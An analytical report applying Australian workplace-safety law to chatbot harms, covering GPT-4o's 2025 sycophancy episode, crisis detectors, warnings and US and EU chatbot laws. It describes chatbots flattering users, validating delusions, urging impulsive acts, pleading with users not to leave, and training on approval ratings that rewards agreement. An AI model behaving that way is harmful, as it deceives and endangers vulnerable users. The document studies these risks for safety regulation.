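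The 28 patients are 0.013 per cent of the total. This percentage measures something different from OpenAI's figures of 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages, although Bergson and colleagues suggest that the figures converge. The hospital figure is a share of patients over more than three years and covers only cases where staff had recorded a harmful effect, while OpenAI's figures cover one week and include distress from any cause. The researchers probably also missed cases at the hospital, because they could find a patient only if someone had written about AI in the notes.

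### One hazard under the legal test

Sycophantic validation of delusional beliefs is a good hazard for trying out the Australian "reasonably practicable" test because OpenAI has published so much about it. No court has applied that test to a chatbot developer, so what follows is an illustration, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

How much effort a developer owes depends on what it knew or should have known at the time. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, describes this as a hypothesis and concludes that the later case reports cannot establish cause. In 2023 a careful developer might therefore have owed little more than some testing and a way to collect reports. By the end of April 2025 OpenAI had published an explanation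 of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so it knew that the hazard existed in a product people were using. In October 2025 it published an estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

Under the legal test, a developer is responsible for what a reasonable developer would have found, even if it did not look or had too few reviewers to find it. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

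Controls were available by October 2025. By then, OpenAI had retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that replies falling short of its standard in difficult mental health conversations had dropped by 65 per cent. That figure measures replies against OpenAI's own standard, so it doesn't show that fewer people became ill. But a developer of similar size would find it hard to argue that nothing could be done.

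A control must also be suitable, and refusing to continue a conversation, the crudest control, may not be. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal during an emotional conversation may make someone in distress feel rejected or ashamed and less inclined to seek help. They propose that the chatbot instead explain its limits, offer a choice of next steps and help the user contact someone. They have no trial to support this, but their argument is a good reason for a developer to test how its chatbot's refusals affect people in distress.

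OpenAI's account does not give the cost of the changes, so suppose a control costs $20 million a year and prevents a third of the cases due to the chatbot. If *r* is 1.05, it prevents about 8,900 cases at roughly $2,250 each. If *r* is only 1.001, it prevents about 190 cases at roughly $107,000 each. (These figures treat the weekly number of cases as the yearly total, which probably overstates the cost per case.) The law sets no price for a psychotic episode, but a developer would struggle to show that even $107,000 was grossly disproportionate to preventing an illness that can put someone in hospital. If the control cost $5 billion, the developer would need a better estimate of *r* to determine whether the cost was grossly disproportionate.

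A developer that reduces users' attachment to its product may also lose revenue, because people who feel attached to a product tend to use it more. The Decoder reports that in a leaked strategy paper from January 2025, OpenAI described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Safe Work Australia advises that wanting to provide a service at a particular price cannot override the duty to keep people safe. Revenue that depends on the hazard should carry even less weight, since otherwise developers of the most habit-forming products would have the strongest excuse for leaving them unchanged.

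The test therefore supports acting on this hazard well before anyone has measured *r*. By late 2025 a large developer knew about the problem, had a workable control and could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. Under the test, it would have to keep reducing the risk until further steps were no longer reasonable. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model would have fewer controls available.

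### Whether lost benefits count as a cost

The legal test requires a business to consider "all relevant matters", so a court could consider benefits to users even though the five listed factors do not mention them. The court would then have to decide how much weight to give those benefits. If a lost benefit counted as a cost, a developer could use it to reject a control only if the loss was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

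That tilt towards safety makes sense when an employer saves money by exposing someone else to danger, but it makes less sense when the control also hurts users. Suppose that a colder chatbot prevents 100 people from becoming psychotic but leaves 300 isolated people severely depressed. It would be perverse to weigh their depression in the same way as the developer's expenses. Harm to health should get equal weight whether the chatbot or the control causes it. The developer's expenses and lost profits should still have to be grossly disproportionate to the risk to justify leaving out the control. The loss of an enjoyable pastime should get more weight than the developer's money but less than harm to health.

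Small benefits to many people are hard to weigh against rare, severe harm. If a chatbot's flattery slightly cheers up 10 million people and makes 100 psychotic, adding up the benefits and harms could favour the flattery, provided each small benefit counts for enough. Many people would reject that result because the 100 did not agree to the harm and nobody can undo it. But an absolute ban on products that cause severe harm would cover almost any product with a billion users.

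A developer can often avoid the choice by using a narrower control. Only the benefits that a control removes should count against it, and a chatbot can stop endorsing delusions while still helping people with their homework. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week, and compares keeping teenagers away from AI to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet. This is a serious argument against banning teenagers from using AI, but it has little bearing on a rule about flattery.

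### People at higher risk

An average can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose one group accounts for a tenth of the people who would show signs of psychosis or mania without using a chatbot. Suppose also that chatbot use raises that group's rate by half and affects nobody else. Then *r* is 1.5 for the group but only 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05 overall, and all of the roughly 27,000 additional cases come from that group. A developer should therefore estimate the risk separately for groups it has reason to think are vulnerable.

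Safe Work Australia lists reasons some workers face higher risks, including inexperience, difficulty understanding safety information, reluctance to raise a problem and previous exposure to the hazard. Teenagers may fit the first two. Someone with growing paranoia may be reluctant to report the chatbot, especially if nobody else agrees with them.

Employers may also have to make changes for an individual worker who has disclosed a need, or whose need they know about. If a user tells a chatbot about an earlier psychotic episode, or the company's software flags the conversation, the developer can fairly claim ignorance only if nobody could reasonably have designed the system to respond. But watching for such signs means analysing very private conversations, and some people may stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect it to report them.

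Controls for known patients would also miss people at the start of an illness. Of the 28 patients that Bergson and colleagues identified, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, but 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so a developer could not have relied on an earlier diagnosis of psychosis to protect those 17. The basic control has to cover everyone, with stronger ones for children and for people who show signs of crisis.

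### Who should decide

Under workplace law, the duty holder makes the first risk assessment, and an inspector or court may later disagree. A chatbot's developer also has to make the first assessment, because it has the usage data and can change the model. But the developer profits from a low estimate of *r*, and outsiders can rarely check that estimate.

The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026 with a promise of stronger protections, shows how far assessments can diverge. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and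 no parent received an alert. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play. The institute wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safe for them, which gives much more weight to these failures than to the schoolwork that OpenAI emphasises.

Clinicians can help judge which replies are dangerous, but they cannot settle the matter alone. Experts consulted by OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether particular replies were desirable. How much comfort to give up to prevent one psychotic episode is also not a clinical question, so users and their families should have a say, including people who have been harmed and people who would lose something they value.

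A general risk management standard would not settle it either. ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety* (2021), a guideline from Australia's national rail safety regulator, warns rail companies that following ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk, is not enough to meet their legal requirements. A chatbot regulator could require each developer to publish the value of *r* it assumed, the evidence for it and the controls it rejected. It could also ask whether the developer would have decided differently if *r* were 1.05 or 1.5. A developer that would have made the same decision has no reason to wait for a better estimate. Otherwise, the regulator should set an interim value, because the developer has too much to gain from choosing it.

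## Choosing controls in order of effectiveness

When a developer has to reduce a risk from a chatbot, the hierarchy of controls puts changes to training first and warnings last, even though warnings are the easiest control to add to a finished product.

| Level | Chatbot measure | Who or what it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop rewarding approval and engagement in training | The developer |
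| Substitution | Offer a less human-like product | The developer |
| Engineering controls | Detectors, session limits, handover to human help | Software, and whoever answers the call |
| Administrative controls | Crisis procedures, staff review | The developer's staff |
| Warnings and education | Labels, reminders, advice | The user |

Workplace codes count warning signs as administrative controls, but warnings have their own row here because a warning to a chatbot user does nothing unless the user acts on it. Victoria also treats information separately. WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health compliance code* explains that, under state regulations in force since December 2025, an employer may rely on information, instruction or training alone only if no other kind of control is reasonably practicable. If the employer combines these measures with other controls, they must not be the main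 control. MinterEllison describes this as more prescriptive than the rules in other states. By analogy, a companion app could not use a banner as its main safeguard if its developer could reasonably change the model.

The ranking comes from long experience with machinery and chemicals, and nobody has tested all five levels on one chatbot, so each measure needs its own evidence that it works.

### Removing the reward for flattery

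On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the problem to the reward signals used to score answers in training. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

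The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because it took the users' approval as evidence that the model was ready, although users' approval had helped to create the fault.

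By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, announce even subtle updates and refine its training to reduce sycophancy. By October 2025 it had retrained its default model with clinicians' help and begun adding tests for emotional reliance to its standard checks. However, OpenAI did not commit in its detailed account of the failure to stop training on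 thumbs-up data.

Research on another company's chatbot suggests that such data can favour potentially harmful conversations. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Users who rate conversations are not typical, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone was harmed. Still, a developer that trained on these ratings without correcting for this could make the hazard worse.

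Time spent chatting is also a poor training reward, because many people in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment kept writing while repeating that they wanted to leave. A model trained to prolong conversations could learn to answer goodbyes manipulatively without anyone intending it.

Removing the buttons would remove only part of the cause, because the people paid to score answers also tend to favour agreement. Some developers replace part of this human scoring with written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Tahseen points out that such principles can require honesty without teaching a model to check a user's account against reality. She proposes that clinicians help decide when questioning a distorted account is the better answer, though nobody has yet shown that this makes models safer.

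A later update can also undo a successful fix. After the April failure, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o had shown the lowest sycophancy rate of the models in the DarkBench tests. The researchers had presumably tested a different version. The *FIGS* results show that the problem remains common.

WorkSafe Victoria accepts that an employer may be unable to eliminate a hazard if doing so would make it impossible to provide the service. This could excuse a developer from removing all agreement, since a chatbot that never agreed would be useless, but it would not excuse letting the chatbot plead with users to stay when they say goodbye, because no service needs that to function.

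### A less human-like product

Substitution would mean replacing a companion that professes love with an assistant that discusses the same worries without claiming to have feelings. Kirk and colleagues' experiment best supports this, because people became less attached to the versions of a model that did not seek a relationship. But the researchers found no measurable difference in mental health.

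*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared a companion with word games over 21 days, found that people who attributed more human qualities to the companion were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships. A less human-like product might therefore have less influence, for better or worse, but the trial did not test a plainer substitute because everyone in the chatbot group used a companion. People who most wanted company were also the most likely to see the chatbot as human. Some users will still attribute a personality to a chatbot even if its developer removes details such as an invented childhood.

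Making a chatbot's tone colder is not enough, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice had the same effect on people whether the tone was warm or mechanical. For example, a chatbot that coldly tells a man his sister has wronged him is still taking his side without evidence. Less warmth in training may help, however. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which, according to its title, training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

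Users may also reject the substitute and move to a more affectionate app with fewer safeguards. The developer's figures would then show an improvement even though those users' exposure had increased.

The next level of the full hierarchy is isolation. This could mean blocking romantic role-play for children while allowing it for adults, but it works only if the developer can tell which users are children.

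### Detectors and the base-rate problem

A detector is a second program that scans a conversation for signs of crisis, delusion or dependence. When it finds them, the system can rewrite the chatbot's reply before the user sees it, switch to a safer model or offer human help. A detector ranks as an engineering control because nobody has to remember to use it.

The difficulty is that few users are in crisis at any one time. Suppose the true share is 0.15 per cent, OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the detector catches 90 per cent of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). For a million users, the results would be:

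| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12 per cent, would be in crisis. There would be about seven false alarms for every true case because users who are not in crisis so outnumber those who are that wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 90 per cent of users in crisis.

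Catching every true case would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to about 13 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent.

A developer could instead run a second check on everyone the first one flagged. If the second detector were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 1,215 true cases and about 100 false alarms would remain, making 92 per cent of the remaining flags correct. However, the two checks together would miss 285 cases instead of 150. In practice the detectors' mistakes would probably overlap, since a novelist's draft of a suicide note could set off both.

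The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline number to eight people to reach one who needs it does little harm, but locking eight accounts or sending the police to eight homes on the same evidence would be indefensible.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports a small test of a detector for one-sided emotional attachment, which the paper calls a parasocial relationship. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship developing, ten showed a sycophantic chatbot without one, and ten showed neither. After each new message, Claude reread the conversation so far and judged five times whether the relationship was parasocial.

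| Rule for blocking | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic conversations blocked | Other conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgements agree | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three agree | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Any one is positive | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest rule gave a perfect score, usually within the first few messages. In one conversation, it gave that score based only on the user's opening remark that the chatbot was "the only source I trust now".

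The detector classified all 30 test conversations correctly, but the sample was too small to rule out a high false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among 20 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. A third of the test conversations were parasocial, whereas OpenAI found signs of possible heightened attachment in only 0.15 per cent of users. At that frequency, a 14 per cent false-alarm rate would make only about one flag in a hundred correct, even if the detector caught every real case. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent would require about 300 harmless conversations without a mistake. The conversations would also need to be real, because Claude wrote the ones it was judging.

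Most of the false alarms under the looser rules were conversations in which the chatbot flattered the user. A regulator might want a detector to catch those too, but the right response would be to correct the chatbot's reply without treating the user as someone in trouble. Cost is another obstacle, because the method used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest that smaller models might do the checking more cheaply.

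### Session limits and handover

A session limit reduces exposure but leaves the hazard unchanged. The evidence for it is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week ban rather than a limit of an hour a night.

Limiting how much a chatbot remembers may be more useful. Tahseen cites research in which memory and personalisation made models agree with users more, and OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. A developer could start a fresh conversation after a certain length, so that the chatbot no longer builds on a user's suspicion that it has already endorsed. But users who are attached to a companion chatbot may be upset if it forgets what they have confided.

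Users can get round a limit by opening another app, and a fixed limit might cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. The developer could suspend the limit whenever a system detects distress, but some users might then learn that expressing distress gets them more time.

Handover means putting the user in touch with a person. The chatbot can display a helpline number, connect the user to a trained counsellor, or alert someone the user has named. The last two require less effort from a person in distress, but they work only if somebody responds. An alert also works only if the system sends it, which ChatGPT failed to do in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

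Automatic handover would also transfer people the detector flagged by mistake. The detector above would flag about 13.6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each week, about 12 million of them wrongly. No crisis service could take all those calls, and the false ones would delay help for everyone else. Automatic handover therefore needs a much stricter threshold than displaying a crisis line's number on the screen.

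### Crisis procedures and staff review

A crisis procedure sets out who reads a flagged conversation, how quickly, and when they may contact someone outside the company. WorkSafe Victoria warns that policies and procedures are not a system of work on their own. Safe Work Australia says administrative controls rank so low because people may ignore or misunderstand a policy.

The GPT-4o release was a failure of this kind, because the procedure did not require anyone to act on the expert testers' doubts. The control is stronger if such doubts can block a release, provided that managers use that power when a launch is due.

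Reviewing OpenAI's 13.6 million weekly flags would also take about 32,000 people working 35 hours a week, assuming each flag took five minutes to read. A second automatic check as accurate as the one described above would reduce this to about 3,800. The reviewers would spend their days reading about suicide and delusions, and their employer would have to protect them from that traumatic material.

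Review is more manageable when staff read a sample of conversations to find faults in the model instead of trying to rescue each user. Staff could read a few hundred and find that the model has begun endorsing users' suspicions after an update, and the developer could then correct it for everyone. Sampling would not give immediate help to a user in crisis.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

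Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that this will prevent dependence. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their February 2026 opinion paper.

The first objection to reminding users that a chatbot is not human is that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding in a companion tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could encourage the dependence it was meant to prevent.

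Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may also hurt them. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are saddened that it is artificial. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. A reminder tells such a person nothing new and draws attention to their loneliness. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, it could encourage someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed the wish to join a chatbot in this way in a final message.

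These mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers did not test a reminder. The best direct evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who showed some participants a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. The banner had no detectable effect, good or bad, on anything they measured. But their participants had only one short conversation about a quarrel, while most people attached to a companion chatbot have had hundreds of conversations with it.

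A reminder is most likely to help someone who has begun to believe the chatbot is conscious. It should probably appear when that belief comes up or when the user asks, not on a timer that might go off while the user is describing a bereavement. Laestadius also wants research on when a chatbot should pause its reminders.

### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested more specific warnings. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw the AI banner. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

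The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and see it as less objective. People were also a little less inclined to use it again, so a warning might reduce exposure. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and no warning reliably changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The trial does not rule out a small benefit from the warnings. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but the margin of error for the two stronger warnings included reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the trial could not compare a warning with fixing the model.

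Ibrahim and colleagues cite older research in which insincere flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show that a warning can fail even for an "ideal Bayesian", an imaginary, perfectly rational user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

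In their simulation, she wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out 50 per cent sure. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, it gives whatever answer best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent evidence to do so. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
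4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

If she believes the chatbot reports honestly, each answer multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more answers for it than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and she needs odds of 99 to 1. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than one user in a hundred would ever become that sure. This is much more common with a sycophantic chatbot, because the more she believes the falsehood, the more likely she is to voice it, and the chatbot then supports it again. When every reply is sycophantic (π = 1), half of users end up convinced of the falsehood.

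The researchers then warned her that the chatbot might flatter her and explained how, but she had to work out how often from its answers. Across 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, the warning greatly reduced the number of users who became convinced of the falsehood. But when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users were still convinced than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery became obvious and she stopped believing it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to discount because some of its answers are honest and worth listening to.

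Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose truths that suited the user. Once the user had been warned, a flattering chatbot that told only the truth misled her more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect.

The result proves that a warning cannot guarantee protection, but it doesn't show how well one would work in practice. The simulated user learns everything from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor. Real people are also less rational than the simulated user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions while using chatbots. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

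### Refusals that cause harm

Refusing to answer stops the chatbot from giving dangerous advice but may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, so this control clearly needs to be checked for new risks.

Ni and Yang describe a user who felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation. The user reported feeling isolated and helpless. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist suddenly ceasing to see a patient, which is a breach of professional ethics. The case is thin evidence because it comes from an anonymous social media post. But the detector example suggests the problem could be widespread, since if seven out of eight flags are wrong, most of the people cut off will not have been in crisis.

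In the proposed alternative, the chatbot explains before any crisis that its safety rules limit some topics. If a crisis develops, it acknowledges the user's distress and explains that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault. It then offers next steps, which might include drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.

Some of the suggested wording might comfort someone in distress, but it could also create a different hazard by making them more dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot talks about what is "safe for both of us", as if it were also at risk, and ends by inviting the user to come back and continue. A trial of the protocol should therefore record whether people contacted another person, as well as whether they felt better.

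### Model changes that feel like bereavement

Replacing a sycophantic model may be the most effective control, but it can hurt the people who were most attached to the old one. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users interpreted the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by a company that had treated a relationship as a product feature, according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

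OpenAI met the same reaction on a larger scale. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and later announced that developers' access to GPT-4o would end in February 2026. Keeman and Keeman report that users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist called its successors cold and soulless. Their protests led OpenAI to restore the old model temporarily for paying users. One researcher whom Keeman and Keeman cite saw the protests as a safety concern, because people had become attached enough to oppose the model's withdrawal.

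This grief is unusual because the loss is unclear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains that users can't be sure whether the companion has gone, because the app still opens and the character may keep its name. Members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) had their own terms for differences between model versions. In about a fifth of their discussions of models, they reported that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version had not changed.

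Badly managed change is also a workplace hazard. Safe Work Australia advises employers to announce changes as early as possible, give the reasons, provide emotional support and accept that people will react in different ways. It also suggests telling customers how changes will affect them.

Most of this would work for chatbots. A developer could give several weeks' notice, explain what will be different and why, and let users save their conversations. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes helping people look back on the relationship and then move towards human company. The old model should not beg users to save it, because that would be another manipulative farewell.

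Consultation would not give attached users a veto, just as an employer does not need workers' agreement to remove a dangerous machine. A developer also cannot always give notice. In April 2025, giving notice would have prolonged users' exposure to a model that encouraged impulsive acts, so OpenAI was right to withdraw it at once. The change to GPT-5 that August, however, was a planned product launch, and OpenAI had time to prepare people for it.

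## Monitoring, incident reporting and enforcement under current law

In April 2025, OpenAI found the fault in its update, judged how serious it was and decided what to tell the public. No US chatbot law required it to report the problem at the time. A dozen states have since passed laws on companion chatbots, and California and New York have each added a second law. California's newer law comes closest to the hazard method, but it mainly protects children and most of it takes effect in July 2027.

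### What the state laws have in common

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), identifies four recurring requirements. All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Ten add protections for minors, usually "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulation and features that maximise engagement. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

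The four do not include a risk assessment. Legislators chose the hazards themselves, and the two controls they all adopted are weak, because telling people that a chatbot is an AI had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, and a referral comes only after someone is in danger.

A few states require more. Oregon requires providers to use clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. Connecticut forbids offering a chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This is close to the idea of a hazard in safety law, which also concerns potential harm. The standard is very strict because a determined tester can get almost any model to misbehave, so its effect depends heavily on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

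### California's two laws

California enacted SB 243, its first companion chatbot law, on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). A provider may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit material for minors, and must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), which compares chatbot rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own policies. The report includes the number of crisis referrals, which shows how often the software displayed a helpline but not whether anyone rang it. The number could rise because more users are in danger or because the software has become better at detecting danger.

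The governor signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Much of the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) follows the hazard method. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator that admits children must evaluate it for several kinds of harm, including severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". The operator must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and explain why if it ran no tests beyond public benchmarks. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it has found.

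The law also lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Several match the hazard register: simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, and praise out of proportion to the context. The list does not include agreeing with a child's unfounded suspicion. If a chatbot simply confirms that a classmate is plotting against the child, the item on disproportionate praise does not apply, so only the general risk assessment might identify the problem.

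By default, children can use the chatbot for one hour per session and two hours a day. They get no push notifications, and the chatbot is limited in what it can remember between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that does not establish its users' ages must give everyone most of the same protections. It can drop them for any user it knows is an adult, such as the lonely man whom the chatbot turned against his sister.

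Two other features weaken the law. Operators must do a new assessment when an update "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs, but they make the initial judgement about whether it does. An update like GPT-4o's, which mainly changed the model's manner, might not seem to qualify. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most Californian laws passed this year take effect, but its own safeguards for children don't start until 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, children in California will have fewer specific protections for those six months.

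Business groups objected to the emotional harm standard while the bill was before the legislature. The *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) argues that children's resilience varies so widely that auditors and courts would struggle to decide what counts as severe. The objection is fair, given how often clinicians disagree about individual replies. But the final law kept the standard and dropped provisions for the attorney general to write procedures for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers. Those provisions, described in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, might have made the standard clearer.

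### New York's list of forbidden features

New York went about it differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve unsafe features that operators may not provide to minors. They include:

- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions
- outputs implying a personal relationship with the user
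- emotional appeals and personal opinions
- flattery or sycophancy
- encouragement to keep the conversations secret or to withdraw from other people

The attorney general can add to the ban other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, except narrow customer service or technical tools and systems that businesses use internally. It therefore almost certainly covers ChatGPT. This settles a doubt raised by Fraser and colleagues, who thought New York's 2025 companion law might not cover general-purpose chatbots. An operator must apply the ban to every user until it has confirmed by an approved method that the user is an adult.

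S9051B bans flattery regardless of whether the developer took reasonable care. It does not require risk assessment or testing. A single reply may be enough to break it, because the definition covers a feature that produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. This matters because even a chatbot that rarely flatters will probably do so eventually. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each flattering reply separately, one such reply to each of 1,000 children could lead to penalties of up to $25 million. For negligent violations affecting the same 1,000 children, California's maximum would be $5 million, and the operator could defend itself by showing that its measures were reasonable.

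Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports two problem cases from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be offering lawful encouragement or breaking the law. The law also restricts the use of health or personal information from an earlier session, so if a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn them. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law raises free-speech problems and could force companies to restrict homework help.

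The peanut example is a good argument for the hazard method, because an assessor asked to consider whether a control creates new risks would probably notice the allergy problem and make an exception for safety information. Under a fixed list, that exception would have to come from the attorney general's rules or a court. But New York's ban is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Brinsa points out that a regulator can learn very little from a policy against flattery about what the chatbot said to a particular child.

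### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

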